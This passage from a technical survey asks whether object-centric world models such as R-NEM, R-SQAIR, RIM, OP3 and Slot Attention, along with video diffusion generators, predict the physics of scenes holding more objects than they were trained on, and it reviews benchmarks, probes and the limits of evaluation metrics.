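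Tracking errors can be harder to notice. If the model swaps the slots of two equal balls as they exchange velocities in a head-on collision, each slot seems to keep its old velocity, except that its position jumps by one ball's diameter. The predicted frames can still be right because equal balls look alike, so a score based on pixels would not reveal the swap. A model could therefore get this kind of collision right without any rule for collisions, and then fail when the balls have different masses or strike each other at an angle.

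Designers often reduce such swaps by carrying slots forward in time. The agent in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), for example, starts its search for objects in each frame from the slots it found in the previous one. Without this step, the same object could end up in a different slot each time.

### R-NEM on six to eight balls

R-NEM, the model that van Steenkiste and colleagues trained on four-ball videos, finds the balls through its own predictions. Each slot predicts the next frame. When the real frame arrives, the model assigns each pixel mainly to the slots that predicted it best, and each slot then updates itself from the errors in its share of the pixels. One slot can predict pixels that move together more easily than pixels that move separately, so the slots tend to settle on one ball each. The researchers also flipped a random fifth of the input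 pixels, because without noise or a similar obstacle the slots can reproduce the image without dividing it into objects.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues checked R-NEM's division of the pixels with the adjusted Rand index, which compares two ways of sorting pixels into groups. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. R-NEM scored about 0.8 on four balls. They take this to mean that a single slot held each ball in roughly 80% of cases, but the index measures agreement about pairs of pixels and doesn't translate exactly into a share of balls.

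R-NEM had lower error than three other networks trained on the same four-ball videos, both on four balls and on six to eight. Two of the others, a plain recurrent network and an LSTM, store the whole scene in one memory. The third, RNN-EM, has the same slots as R-NEM but no function for computing how one slot affects another.

R-NEM and RNN-EM held up much better with the extra balls than the LSTM, whose score became far worse relative to the baseline of repeating the current frame. The plain recurrent network also lost less than the LSTM, but probably because it had never learned to predict four balls well. A small drop therefore means little unless the model predicted well before the balls were added.

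Much of this success can come from separating the balls. RNN-EM has no way to calculate a collision between two slots, yet it handled extra balls much better than the LSTM did. One likely reason is that the models received the real frame at every step of this test, so a model that missed a rebound was wrong for only a frame or so before a new frame showed where the ball went. R-NEM's lower error on colliding balls is better evidence that it had learned something about how balls affect each other.

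Rollouts remove this help. R-NEM's ten-frame rollouts were mostly very accurate, with each ball close to its correct place and shape. When they failed, it was often because one slot held more than one ball. The scores for six to eight balls cover only next-frame prediction, so we can't tell from them how quickly rollouts of crowded scenes would go wrong. If crowding makes balls share slots more often, these rollouts should fail more often too.

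Van Steenkiste and colleagues also tested tracking in videos where an invisible curtain hid part of the scene. They trained the models on three balls of equal mass. R-NEM's error was 46.2, compared with 59.3 for the LSTM and 94.6 for the plain recurrent network. In one example, a ball collided while fully hidden, and R-NEM correctly predicted that it would come out at the bottom of the curtain instead of the side. More balls would mean more hidden collisions, but the researchers did not test the curtain with a different number of balls.

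R-NEM separated four balls better and had a lower error, especially on collisions, when it was trained with eight slots instead of five. This supports the view that some of the errors in motion began as errors in finding the balls. But the competition for pixels made training unstable with more than about ten slots, so the model could not be given dozens of spare ones.

### Why the next frame is a weak test

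Cenzato, Testolin and Zorzi (2019), in *On the difficulty of learning and predicting the long-term dynamics*, show how far a network's accuracy on the next frame can differ from its accuracy over a rollout. They trained and tested several networks on videos of three bouncing balls. None kept a separate representation for each ball.

The best network tested by Cenzato and colleagues, a convolutional LSTM, had a mean squared error of 0.58 when predicting the next frame, compared with 93 for predicting empty frames. It placed the balls within about two pixels of their true positions in an image 60 pixels wide. But when the researchers had the networks predict the next 20 frames, most could no longer predict the motion correctly after the first few. In the convolutional LSTM's predictions, the balls stretched into large blobs.

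If networks can fail this badly with the number of balls they trained on, a good next-frame score on eight balls can't show that a model could simulate them accurately.

### Other models on the same balls

*R-SQAIR* (Stanić and Schmidhuber, 2019) finds objects in a different way. It builds on SQAIR, which looks at one small patch of the image at a time and stores what it finds there as an object. In each new frame, SQAIR first updates the objects carried over from the previous frame and then searches for new ones. It works out how objects affect one another by going through them in sequence, so it can't directly include the effects of objects it hasn't reached yet. R-SQAIR adds a module that compares all pairs of objects at once.

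The researchers tested two such modules: the interaction function from R-NEM and a relational memory core, which relates objects through attention. They cropped the images so that balls could leave the view and return. They trained the models on four balls, tested them on six to eight, and scored each by the log-likelihood of the balls in collision, where higher is better.

| Model | Four balls | Six to eight balls |
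|---|---|---|
| SQAIR | 0.21 | −164.1 |
| R-SQAIR with interaction function | 1.95 | −96.7 |
| R-SQAIR with memory core | 3.62 | −97 |

Stanić and Schmidhuber take the pairwise modules' much larger lead on the crowded videos as a sign of better generalisation. The memory core outperformed the interaction function on four balls but not on the crowded videos, so results on four balls would have been a poor guide to which module handled extra balls better.

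But all three scores also fell steeply. More collisions alone can't explain this, because they would have made a positive score larger if the models had predicted each collision as well as before. The models must have predicted the colliding balls much less accurately, perhaps because of pile-ups or because they failed to find some of the balls. According to Stanić and Schmidhuber, R-SQAIR computes up to four object representations at each time step. If that limit also applied to the crowded videos, the model could not have represented every ball, whatever it had learned about collisions.

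*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019) describes RIM, a network that divides its memory into modules. At each step, the modules compete for the input, and only the few to which it is most relevant are updated. The researchers trained RIM on the same four-ball videos, gave it 15 real frames of six to eight balls, and had it predict the next 35. Its error was substantially lower than an LSTM's, and doubling the LSTM's size did not close the gap. They also trained RIM on three moving balls and tested it on one to six. It again did better than an LSTM, but only at predicting one step ahead.

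Unlike slots in the usual sense, each module has its own weights, so what one learns about a collision doesn't automatically carry over to the others. Early in training, the active modules roughly matched the balls' locations, but the match weakened as the predictions improved. All the modules also feed into one network that draws the image, and the researchers warn that this network may fail in new scenes even if the modules don't. They add that their pixel error is unreliable after about ten predicted frames, so it is little help in judging accuracy over most of the 35-frame rollout.

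### A comparison with models trained on crowded videos

*RigLSTM* (2023) compares training on four balls with training on six to eight for five networks, including its own version of RIM. The R-NEM and R-SQAIR experiments did not include a model trained on six to eight balls. The researchers gave each network 15 real frames and measured its error over the next ten. RigLSTM and EntNet, like RIM, divide their memory into separate cells. The table shows the best of five runs on six to eight balls.

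| Network | Transfer error | Within-count error | Transfer ÷ within-count |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 72.8 | 28.8 | 2.5 |
| GridLSTM | 72.0 | 37.4 | 1.9 |
| EntNet | 66.6 | 34.9 | 1.9 |
| RIM | 57.1 | 32.6 | 1.7 |
| RigLSTM | 49.2 | 31.5 | 1.6 |

Of the five models, the LSTM had the lowest error on crowded scenes when trained on crowded videos (within-count error) and the highest when trained on videos of four balls (transfer error).

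Crowded videos were not much harder to predict for models trained on them. RIM's error was 32.4 when the researchers trained and tested it on four balls, and 32.6 when they used six to eight for both. The LSTM's error was lower on six to eight balls than on four. Almost all of the increase in error therefore came from changing the number of balls between training and testing. It is surprising that crowding mattered so little, because errors should grow much faster in a fuller box. Ten frames may be too short for that effect to dominate, and crowded videos also provide more collisions to learn from.

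The networks also did worse when tested on fewer balls than they were trained on. After training on six to eight balls, their errors on four balls were 37% to 53% higher than those of networks trained on four. Interaction networks given the true states did as well or better on smaller scenes, as described earlier. A video with fewer balls has fewer collisions and fewer chances to confuse one ball with another, so it should be easier to predict for a network that has learned a general collision rule. These networks seem to have fitted their predictions partly to the number of balls in their training videos.

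None of the five models applies one shared function to every object, so we can't tell from the table how R-NEM would perform in the same comparison. The table does show that dividing a model's memory into parts helps somewhat, even without a shared function.

### Building towers with more blocks

Veerapaneni and colleagues trained OP3, their slot-based model, on 60,000 pairs of images of one to five blocks. The first image in each pair shows a block held in the air, and the second shows the scene after the block has fallen and settled. The model has to predict the second image from the first.

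In the test, the model had to help build a tower of up to nine blocks shown in a goal image. A planner used the model to predict the results of 1,000 possible drops at a time, kept the best tenth, and searched again near those. The researchers counted a tower as correct only if every block ended up close enough to its target.

The planner built 82% of the towers correctly with OP3, 76% with O2P2, and 24% with SAVP. O2P2 also treats all objects alike but receives their correct outlines, while SAVP is a video predictor without separate object representations. Having to find the blocks evidently did not put OP3 at a disadvantage here. Veerapaneni and colleagues suggest that it may even have helped, because OP3 interprets each block in the context of the whole image, while O2P2 encodes each one separately.

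These percentages don't isolate the effect of extra blocks. The test towers had shapes, such as bridges and pyramids, that never occurred in training, and the score combines towers of different sizes. The planner also affects the result, because a prediction only has to be good enough to pick a suitable drop. The model predicts the settled scene directly, so it doesn't have to simulate a long chain of collisions.

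A second experiment gives an idea of how much the planner matters. Veerapaneni and colleagues trained OP3 on scenes with two blocks, then had it rearrange one, two or three blocks. This time they measured the share of blocks that ended up in the right place.

| Blocks | Planner chooses a point in the image | Planner chooses a slot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 91% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% |
| 3 | 41% | 55% |

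Accuracy on two blocks was 25 percentage points higher when the planner chose a slot and picked up the object it represented, instead of guessing where in the image to grab. Three blocks were more than OP3 had trained on, but they also required a longer plan. When the planner chose points in the image, accuracy fell by 18 points from one block to two and by 14 from two to three, so the drop was no larger beyond the training range. When it chose slots, accuracy fell more from two blocks to three than from one to two. It is therefore unclear how much the third block itself hurt the predictions.

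### Too few slots and too many

Researchers can test perception separately by asking a model only to divide still images into objects. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020) describes such a test for Slot Attention, in which slots compete for parts of the image over several rounds. The researchers trained the model on images of up to six simple solids and tested it on images of up to ten. They used 11 slots throughout and increased the rounds from three in training to five in the test. In the examples they show, the model divides these larger scenes into objects, and some results still improved with more rounds.

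This success depended on having spare slots. *Adaptive Slot Attention* (2024) reports that a model with six slots can't properly separate the objects in an image with more than six. The model then has to put several objects in one slot or leave some out. In an extreme case, van Steenkiste and colleagues trained R-NEM with four slots on the video game Space Invaders, and it grouped whole columns of aliens that moved in similar ways, sometimes together with the player's spaceship. Such groups can be enough to predict the next frame well, but a dynamics model can't use them to work out what happens when a bullet hits one alien.

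Too many slots cause a different problem. *Adaptive Slot Attention* found that a model with 11 slots tends to split the background into several pieces when an image contains few objects. A dynamics model then receives these pieces as extra inputs and has to learn to ignore them, because they aren't objects that can collide.

A model with enough slots can still divide crowded images badly. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) measured how closely models' slots matched the true objects in a scene. The match got worse as the number of objects rose, but less so in models with more slots. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) points out that slots learned without labels are components of an image and are not guaranteed to match physical objects.

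A tester can provide enough slots for a count test in two ways. One is to train with spare slots, as in the Slot Attention experiment, so that the number of slots never changes. The dynamics model is then trained on empty slots, but the designer has to know in advance how many objects the test will contain. The other is to add slots at test time, as van Steenkiste and colleagues did. The designer then doesn't need to know the number of objects in advance, but the number of effects the dynamics model has to combine changes, which is probably why R-NEM did worse on extra balls without its learned weights.

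In both cases, a person gives the model information about the number of objects that it would otherwise have to infer. Recent systems often still rely on this. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* sets the number of slots to the largest number of objects that an image can contain. *Adaptive Slot Attention* instead chooses a number for each image, and its choices were almost perfect on images of up to ten simple solids. *MetaSlot* (2025) also aims to remove the fixed number. These methods could make count tests fairer if they work as well with more objects than they were trained on.

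### Recent video predictors and world models

Few slot-based video predictors and world models from 2025 and 2026 have been tested with more objects than they were trained on. Most evaluations use familiar kinds of scene and vary the length of the rollout or the quality of the slots. *MOSH-WM* (2026), for example, gave models six real frames of moving objects and had them generate the next 30.

Work on slot quality helps show where errors arise. *Selective Synergistic Learning for Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) combined three methods of finding objects with the same type of dynamics model, SlotFormer, which predicts future slots from past ones. On one set of videos, the agreement between predicted and true object outlines ranged from 50.7 to 68.9 out of 100, depending on the method. On another, all three scored between 70 and 71. Better slots can therefore improve predictions a great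 deal without changing the dynamics model's design, though this score partly measures the quality of the slots themselves.

*TextOCVP* (2025) is an exception because it changes the number of objects. It describes a model that predicts a video from one image and a written instruction, such as to put a certain block in a certain bowl. The researchers trained the model on scenes with a robot arm and six blocks or bowls, then tested it on scenes with eight. They compared it with a video predictor that has no slots, using a measure of how different two images look to people.

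Over nine predicted frames, this error rose by 22.6% for TextOCVP and by 37.5% for the model without slots. Over 19 frames, it rose by 15.4% and 25.3%. A second measure, structural similarity, showed almost no difference between the two models. New colours were less of a problem than extra objects, raising TextOCVP's error by only 6.4% over nine frames.

This is encouraging for slots, but a mild test of physics. The robot moves one block in each video, so the two extra objects mostly stay still. The researchers did not report a within-count error for eight objects.

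Even with six objects, the model did much better with ten slots than with eight, though eight should be enough for the objects, the arm and the background. The researchers suggest that the model used the spare slots as working memory. If so, extra objects could worsen its performance by taking up these slots, unless the tester also adds slots.

In robotics, Mattes and colleagues list a control system that learned from images of three objects and generalised to six. They also note that the world model from Feng, Lippe and Magliacane was tested with three to eight objects on pushing and toggling, but not on stacking or other precise placement. As with OP3's towers, success at a task is indirect evidence about prediction, because a system can choose a good action from a rough forecast.

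*Modeling What Changes* (2026) reports one of the few recent comparisons of how a model does on familiar and unfamiliar numbers of objects. The researchers trained an object-centric world model for manipulation tasks on scenes with one number of objects, then tested it on scenes with a different number. Changing the number barely lowered the model's average F1 score, which rates yes-or-no judgements on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.832 when the numbers matched and 0.827 when they differed.

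Its rollouts were much less impressive, even when the number of objects was the same as in training. After 20 steps, its error with three objects was 0.373, compared with 0.277 for predicting that nothing would change. With eight objects, its error was 0.182, compared with 0.108 for predicting no change. The model kept still objects in place, but it predicted the moving ones about as badly as if it had assumed they would stay still.

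## Do large video generators generalise to new combinations and numbers of objects?

Commercial video generators such as Sora and Veo can turn a single image into a realistic video, and many researchers discuss them as possible simulators of the physical world. But nobody outside the companies can properly test them with more objects than they were trained on, because the companies have not disclosed the training videos. If those videos came from the internet, they probably include scenes with dozens of moving objects, such as traffic, crowds and games of pool, so it is unclear how many objects a test would need to exceed the number in training.

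Further training on simple scenes doesn't solve this problem. *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (2026) describes a pretrained generator that researchers adapted to a video-analysis task by training it on synthetic videos with one object each. It then handled real videos with several objects. But the generator had already learned from a huge collection of other videos, and the researchers credit that earlier training, so the result doesn't show that it generalised from one object to several.

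Text prompts can also reveal the outcome that the model is being tested on. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that if a prompt mentions a falling apple, we can't tell whether the apple falls because the model has learned how things move or because the prompt described it falling.

### A generator with known training data

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) avoided these problems by training generators from scratch on simulated videos, without text. It used video diffusion models, the type behind most current generators. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until a video remains. It usually produces all the frames together, rather than feeding each frame back in to predict the next, as a rollout does. A separate network compresses the frames for the diffusion model and decompresses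 its output. Kang and colleagues had pretrained this network on ordinary images and videos.

Kang and colleagues' first experiments used three simple kinds of motion: a ball moving at constant speed, a ball thrown sideways and falling, and two balls colliding head-on. The model received the first three of 32 frames, enough to work out each ball's velocity, and generated the rest. They varied the training set from 30,000 to 3 million videos and the model from 22.5 million to 310 million parameters.

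In training, the balls had radii of 0.7 to 1.5 units and speeds of 1 to 4. On new videos within those ranges, the largest model's average velocity error for constant motion was 0.012, close to the 0.010 error from measuring velocities in the true videos. On videos with sizes or speeds outside them, its error was 0.427. More data and larger models did not reliably reduce this error. The middle-sized model's error outside the ranges was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

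The law in this case is simple, since the ball just keeps its velocity. Compression can't explain the failure, because compressing and restoring the true videos gave an error of only 0.0105. Pretraining did not fix the failure. When Kang and colleagues trained Stable Video Diffusion, an existing generator, on the same task, its error was 0.051 within the ranges and 0.908 outside them.

In the collision experiment, the researchers left some combinations of the two balls' speeds out of the training data. The models' errors stayed small where training combinations surrounded the missing ones, but became large beyond the edge of the training data. This fits Nam and colleagues' condition that each variable must stay within its training range. In a test that goes from four balls to eight, the number of balls is outside that range.

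### Copying the nearest example

Kang and colleagues conclude that outside the training range, the models imitate similar training videos instead of applying a general law. In one experiment, they trained a model on balls moving at speeds of 2.5 to 4 and tested it on slower ones. The generated balls tended to speed up towards the training range. When the training set also included mirror-image videos, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction after the frames given to the model, perhaps because a mirror-image video was the closest match.

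In another experiment, all the training balls were red and all the squares were blue. When the model was given the first frames of a blue ball or a red square, it turned the ball into a blue square and the square into a red ball. It kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 tests. Similar comparisons suggested that colour had the highest priority, followed by size, velocity and shape.

One possible explanation is that the model makes whichever change alters the fewest pixels. Turning a ball into a square changes only the edges, while turning red into blue changes the whole object. Kang and colleagues tested this with a ball and a ring, where changing the shape also alters many pixels, and found that the model sometimes changed the colour instead.

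If a generator trained on four balls treated an eight-ball scene the same way, it might erase or merge some of the balls so that the scene looked more like its training data. This is a guess, because these experiments used only one or two objects.

In *Learning How the World Evolves*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on five kinds of motion, again with one or two balls. A standard diffusion model's average position error rose from 0.069 within the training range to 0.369 outside it. Their own model's error rose from 0.044 to 0.057.

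Their model summarises each frame as the positions and sizes of visual features. It calculates the features' velocity and acceleration from the first three frames, and a neural network predicts only how the acceleration will change. That change is zero for a ball moving at any constant speed, so the design contains most of the law before training. Without this calculation, the model's error outside the range was 0.273.

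The result shows that video models can extrapolate when their design suits the task, but not that this model could handle more balls. The model reduces each feature to a single central position, so if one feature responded to two identical balls, that position would fall in the empty space between them.

### New combinations of familiar objects

Kang and colleagues' models did better on new combinations of objects than on unfamiliar speeds. The researchers used PHYRE, a simulator of two-dimensional puzzles in which balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 combinations, or templates. They kept ten templates for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos per template. Ten people judged whether the generated videos looked physically plausible.

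| Parameters | Training templates | Implausible videos, familiar templates | Implausible videos, held-out templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

The six-template set already included every type of interaction between two kinds of object. A model that had learned a separate, reusable rule for each pair should have handled the ten new templates, but about two-thirds of the tested model's videos looked wrong.

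Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement with 30 and 60 templates to the greater variety of combinations. This is plausible, but the number of training videos also rose from 600,000 to 6 million, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The test with 60 templates was also fairly easy. Each template has 16 neighbours that differ from it by one object, because any of its four objects can be replaced with any of the four unused kinds. Only nine other templates were held out, so at least seven of each test template's neighbours were in the training set.

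The judges also had an easier question to answer than in most count tests. They gave their first impression of whether a video obeyed physical laws, without checking whether each object went where the simulator sent it, so a plausible but inaccurate collision could pass.

### Was the number of objects varied?

Kang and colleagues did not test their models on more objects than the models were trained on. The number of separate bodies differed a little between templates because some of the eight kinds of object were groups, such as a set of black balls, but the researchers did not treat that number as a variable.

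The experiment that came closest to testing a larger number of objects used a red ball and a blue square. In every training video, one moved while the other stayed still. When both moved in the test, the model generated both motions correctly. The number of moving objects had doubled, but the objects did not affect each other, so the model only had to combine two separate motions.

A video generator can get the number of objects wrong. In another experiment, the training videos showed either two balls colliding or a ball bouncing off a wall, but the red ball never appeared in the bouncing videos. When a test required both events, the red ball sometimes disappeared after the collision. A video generator isn't guaranteed to keep every ball, unlike an interaction network, which outputs a state for each ball it receives. Objects also vanished, split or changed shape in many of the implausible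 PHYRE videos.

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a video diffusion model on one number of interacting objects and tests it on a larger number. Researchers have run related tests on image generators. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that image generators could go only slightly beyond the range of their training data in the size, position, rotation and number of objects. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) found that accuracy on unseen pairs of objects fell quickly as the researchers withheld more pairs from training, and that models often drew only one object.

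These results concern how well generators draw the objects an instruction asks for, rather than physics. A video generator given the first frames of a scene with eight balls only has to keep those eight, without having to produce them from an instruction.

### Longer chains of collisions

Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026), in *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, come closest to measuring how the number of balls affects a video generator. They trained and tested separate models on videos of one ball and of five, so they did not measure whether a model trained on fewer balls can handle more. But they identified a reason why it might not.

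The researchers gave each model five frames and compared videos of different lengths. They measured a local error: for each generated frame, they took the balls' positions and velocities from five frames earlier in the same generated video, ran the true simulator from there, and compared its result with the generated frame. This measure would also suit tests that vary the number of objects, because it doesn't count an early mistake against every later frame, and such mistakes grow quickly in a crowded box.

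With one ball, the error stayed about the same as the videos got longer, but with five, the error of a standard diffusion model rose. Balls passed through each other, swapped colours, merged or split in two. A model that generated the frames in order, a few at a time, had a lower error, which stayed nearly flat.

Diaz Chao and colleagues attribute the difference to how many calculations must be done in sequence. A single ball hits only the walls, so a formula can give its position at any later time. With several balls, each collision can change which balls collide next, so the tenth collision may depend on the outcome of the ninth. A standard diffusion model generates all the frames together with a network that has a fixed number of layers. The number of layers limits how long a chain of collisions the model can work through, much as three rounds of message passing limit how far a push can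 travel in a propagation network.

In the experiments, taking more than about 50 steps to remove the noise gave no consistent benefit. The researchers also prove that, in principle, extra steps can't enable the model to handle longer chains. When the first frames determine the whole future, a perfect noise-removing network could recover that future in one evaluation, so repeating the evaluation can't make up for a long calculation the network is unable to do. The proof assumes a perfect network, and its application to bouncing balls relies on the widely held belief that some step-by-step calculations have no fast parallel shortcut.

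By the earlier estimate, eight balls produce about 4.7 times as many collisions as four in the same box. A generator might therefore fail on eight balls even if it had learned exactly how two balls rebound, because the chain of collisions was too long for its network. A tester could check this by shortening the eight-ball videos until they contained about as many collisions as the four-ball ones.

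### Current generators at a tipping point

Tests of commercial and open generators must not depend on knowing what was in the training data. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) meets this requirement by comparing a model's predictions for two nearly identical images. For example, one image shows a box resting just far enough onto a table to stay put, and the other shows the box a few millimetres further out, where it will fall. A model solves the pair only if it generates the correct outcome for both images.

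Random guessing would solve 25% of the pairs. None of the 11 generators solved more than 5.3% of the simulated pairs. The best model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3% of the pairs showing real scenes, many of which the researchers had made by editing photographs.

The below-chance scores are what one would expect from models that mostly ignore the deciding detail, so they don't mean that the models had learned the physics backwards. In 89% of the simulated pairs with a clear result, a model showed the same outcome for both images, so one of the two had to be wrong. If it assigned the two outcomes at random in the remaining 11%, it would get both images right in about 5.5% of the pairs.

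Predicting the effect of millimetre differences is a demanding test, so Luo and colleagues also moved objects gradually from one side of the tipping point to the other. The three video models in this test hardly changed their predictions, even at the extremes. In a separate comparison, generators changed their predicted outcome about as often when the movement didn't affect the actual outcome as when it did.

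The images contained enough information to get the answers right. An AI agent that writes programs measured the images and solved 93.3% of the real pairs. Running a physics simulation from its measurements changed less than 1% of its answers, so most of the difficulty was in reading the state of the scene.

Luo and colleagues then gave the generators a description of what would happen and had them draw it. The best model's average score over real and simulated pairs rose from 18.3% to 73.7%. The generators could often draw the correct future but could not predict it. Drawing was also a problem, since the best model still got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong when given the answer.

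### Scenes that combine several laws

*Apple-π* (2026) tests whether generators can combine physical laws within one scene. Its 400 videos include free fall, collisions and motion at constant speed. In some, one kind of motion leads into another, as when an object slides down a ramp and flies off the end. The researchers write quantities such as mass and speed on the first frame. They then score models on reading these labels, identifying objects, choosing the right formula, predicting a later position and generating the full motion. The table shows the video models' average scores, from 0 to 1.

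| Model | Gravity | Momentum | Newton's first law | Several laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.450 | 0.510 | 0.495 | 0.389 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 0.347 | 0.375 | 0.459 | 0.387 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.288 | 0.314 | 0.420 | 0.235 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.245 | 0.274 | 0.344 | 0.200 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 0.128 | 0.205 | 0.272 | 0.183 |

Scenes with several laws were generally harder, but they were the hardest category for only three of the five models. Lower scores on these scenes may not mean that a model had trouble combining laws. If it gets the speed at the bottom of the ramp wrong, it will also get the flight that follows wrong, even if it can predict flight correctly from the right speed.

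The scores also include skills that have little to do with prediction. Seedance 2.0 averaged 0.473 overall but 0.315 for generating the full motion. Neither this benchmark nor the Flip Test measures how performance changes with the number of objects.

### Physics inside the generator

A generator may contain more information about physics than its videos show. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, looked for this information in the internal activity of three pretrained video diffusion models. They used real and simulated videos of possible and impossible events, such as an object vanishing. For each video, they ran the generator's noise-removal process backwards to estimate the internal states that would have produced it.

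They then trained linear probes on these states to judge whether a single video was physically possible. A linear probe is a simple classifier that adds up the internal activity with learned weights. Probes on the best of the three generators, WAN-1.3B, were right 81.27% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. Probes on a version of V-JEPA 2, a model that learns by predicting missing parts of videos in its own internal representation, were right 71.36% of the time.

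The compressed videos that go into the generator gave only 50%, so the generator's own processing made the information readable. The researchers also used videos of thrown balls from Kang and colleagues' simulator. A linear readout recovered each ball's starting position almost perfectly. For starting velocity, R² ranged from 0.88 to at least 0.99, depending on the generator.

Generators don't have the same advantage in other tests. *Do Video Foundation Models Understand Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compared V-JEPA with the generator LTX-Video and other models on two different benchmarks, and V-JEPA did best overall. The ranking seems to depend on the videos and the probing method, so WAN-1.3B's ten-point lead is weaker evidence than the finding that probes work on generators at all.

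### Why the videos can still be wrong

Judging a finished video is easier than predicting one. A probe that detects an impossible event can use frames in which the event has already happened, but a model generating a video has to predict the outcome from the first frame or frames. Similarly, someone watching billiards can notice that one ball has passed through another without being able to predict where either will stop.

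Similarly, the probes that recovered a thrown ball's velocity had access to the whole throw. They showed that the generator represents motion it has already processed, but not that it can calculate the next collision.

A generator may also contain information that it doesn't use. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) notes that a linear probe measures what a readout can extract, not what the model relies on. Esmati and colleagues tested this by adding noise to one layer at a time while the model generated videos. In WAN-1.3B, noise in the early layers reduced the videos' plausibility most, as judged by the probes, but physical plausibility was easiest to read from much later layers. They suggest that the model establishes physical structure early, and that this structure becomes easy to read only later. They acknowledge that their experiments don't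 show that the model represents physical laws.

How a model stores physical information may matter for count tests. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* examined video encoders, which represent videos but don't generate them. To change the direction of motion that a probe read from an encoder, the researchers had to adjust dozens of dimensions together. They take this as evidence that the encoders don't store physics as a compact set of variables, as a physics engine does, though they think the representation is still good enough for physical predictions.

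A physics engine handles an extra ball by adding another copy of the same few variables. A generator that instead spreads the motion of the whole scene across shared dimensions may have no equally simple way to add a ball. Researchers could test this by training a generator and a set of probes on four-ball videos, then applying both to eight-ball videos. If the probes still recovered every ball's position and velocity but the generated motion was wrong, the generator would probably be failing to predict or draw the motion. If the probes failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the generator might represent the extra balls in a form that probes trained on four balls can't decode.

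## If a model passes, has it learned general physics?

A model that passes the test has predicted scenes with more objects well, but it hasn't necessarily learned general physics. The designer may have built the generality in, the score may have mostly measured straight-line motion, or the model may use a wrong rule that happens to fit. The model's rule may also work only for the masses, materials and forces in its training scenes.

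### How much did the designer supply?

An interaction network applies the same function to every pair of objects and sums the effects on each object, so it doesn't have to learn that the same law applies to eight balls as to four. Battaglia and colleagues built in other physical assumptions too. They left the objects' absolute positions out of the network's input, so it could not learn a law that varied from place to place. They also used the predicted velocities to update the objects' positions outside the network, so it didn't have to learn how velocity changes position.

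The network still had to learn the pair rule, which was not trivial. The balls varied in size and mass, and their coefficient of restitution, the share of their approach speed that two objects keep when they rebound, ranged from 0.4 to 1. Removing the pair function raised the error on six balls from 0.0020 to 0.074, the same as assuming constant velocity.

A pass therefore shows that the network learned the pair rule well enough to use it in larger scenes, and that adding up pair effects works in the simulated world. It doesn't show that the network learned on its own that the rule stays the same regardless of the number of balls.

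A pass multiplies the odds that a model has learned the law by P(pass | law) / P(pass | no law). Suppose a model that has learned the law passes 95% of the time. If models without the law pass only 5% of the time, the ratio is 19. If a shared pair function raises that 5% to 60%, because a rough rule fitted to pairs in small scenes often works for pairs in larger ones, the ratio falls to about 1.6. These percentages are invented, but the same score is weaker evidence when a model's design makes it easier to pass without learning the law.

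It would help to know how often unstructured networks pass, but the early experiments provide little evidence about this. The unstructured network that Battaglia and colleagues tested never learned the original task, so their result doesn't show whether an unstructured network that had learned to predict six balls could also predict nine.

One reply to this objection is that people may have similar assumptions built in. Van Steenkiste and colleagues gave their model assumptions about objects and interactions, and left it to learn what the objects are and how they behave. They point to the infant research described earlier, which may suggest that people have an innate bias of this kind. If people can understand physics with such assumptions built in, the assumptions alone don't rule out that a network understands it too.

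Scientific theories also rely on such assumptions. Newtonian mechanics assumes that forces add and that one law covers any number of bodies, but we don't conclude that physicists who use it fail to understand gravity.

But physicists can discover that an assumption is wrong and replace it. When pair energies don't account for the energy of three atoms, they can add a three-body term. An interaction network can't redesign itself, so if adding up pair effects failed, its designers would have to fix it. The objection is therefore mostly about who deserves credit for the generality. That matters little to an engineer who needs a simulator for larger scenes, but a great deal to anyone asking whether a network can get from a few objects to a general law by learning alone.

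### What an average score can hide

Collisions between balls are so rare in the bouncing-ball data from Battaglia and colleagues that a model that lets balls pass through each other would predict a ball's next velocity correctly on more than 99% of time steps. With nine balls in the same box instead of six, each ball hits another about 1.6 times as often, so the model would still be correct on more than 98% of time steps and would seem to pass.

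Mean squared error penalizes large mistakes more heavily. This box has no gravity, so a constant-velocity prediction is exactly right between collisions, and its whole error of 0.074 comes from collisions. If collisions make up at most 1% of the test data, this baseline's average error on collision steps is at least 7.4.

The interaction network's error of 0.0020 could also come almost entirely from collisions. Its error on those steps would then be at least 0.20, a hundred times the overall average. That would still be 97% below the baseline's error on the same steps. This comparison clearly shows that the network had learned a lot about collisions, which the raw average alone does not show.

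A more direct method is to score the colliding balls separately, as van Steenkiste and colleagues did. Their results for the videos with an invisible curtain show why it helps to have both scores.

| Model | Error on the whole image | Error on colliding balls |
|---|---|---|
| R-NEM | 46.2 | 2.33 |
| LSTM | 59.3 | 2.72 |
| Plain recurrent network | 94.6 | 4.14 |

The LSTM's error was 28% higher than R-NEM's on the whole image but only 17% higher on colliding balls. So some of R-NEM's advantage must have come from something other than predicting collisions, perhaps tracking balls behind the curtain.

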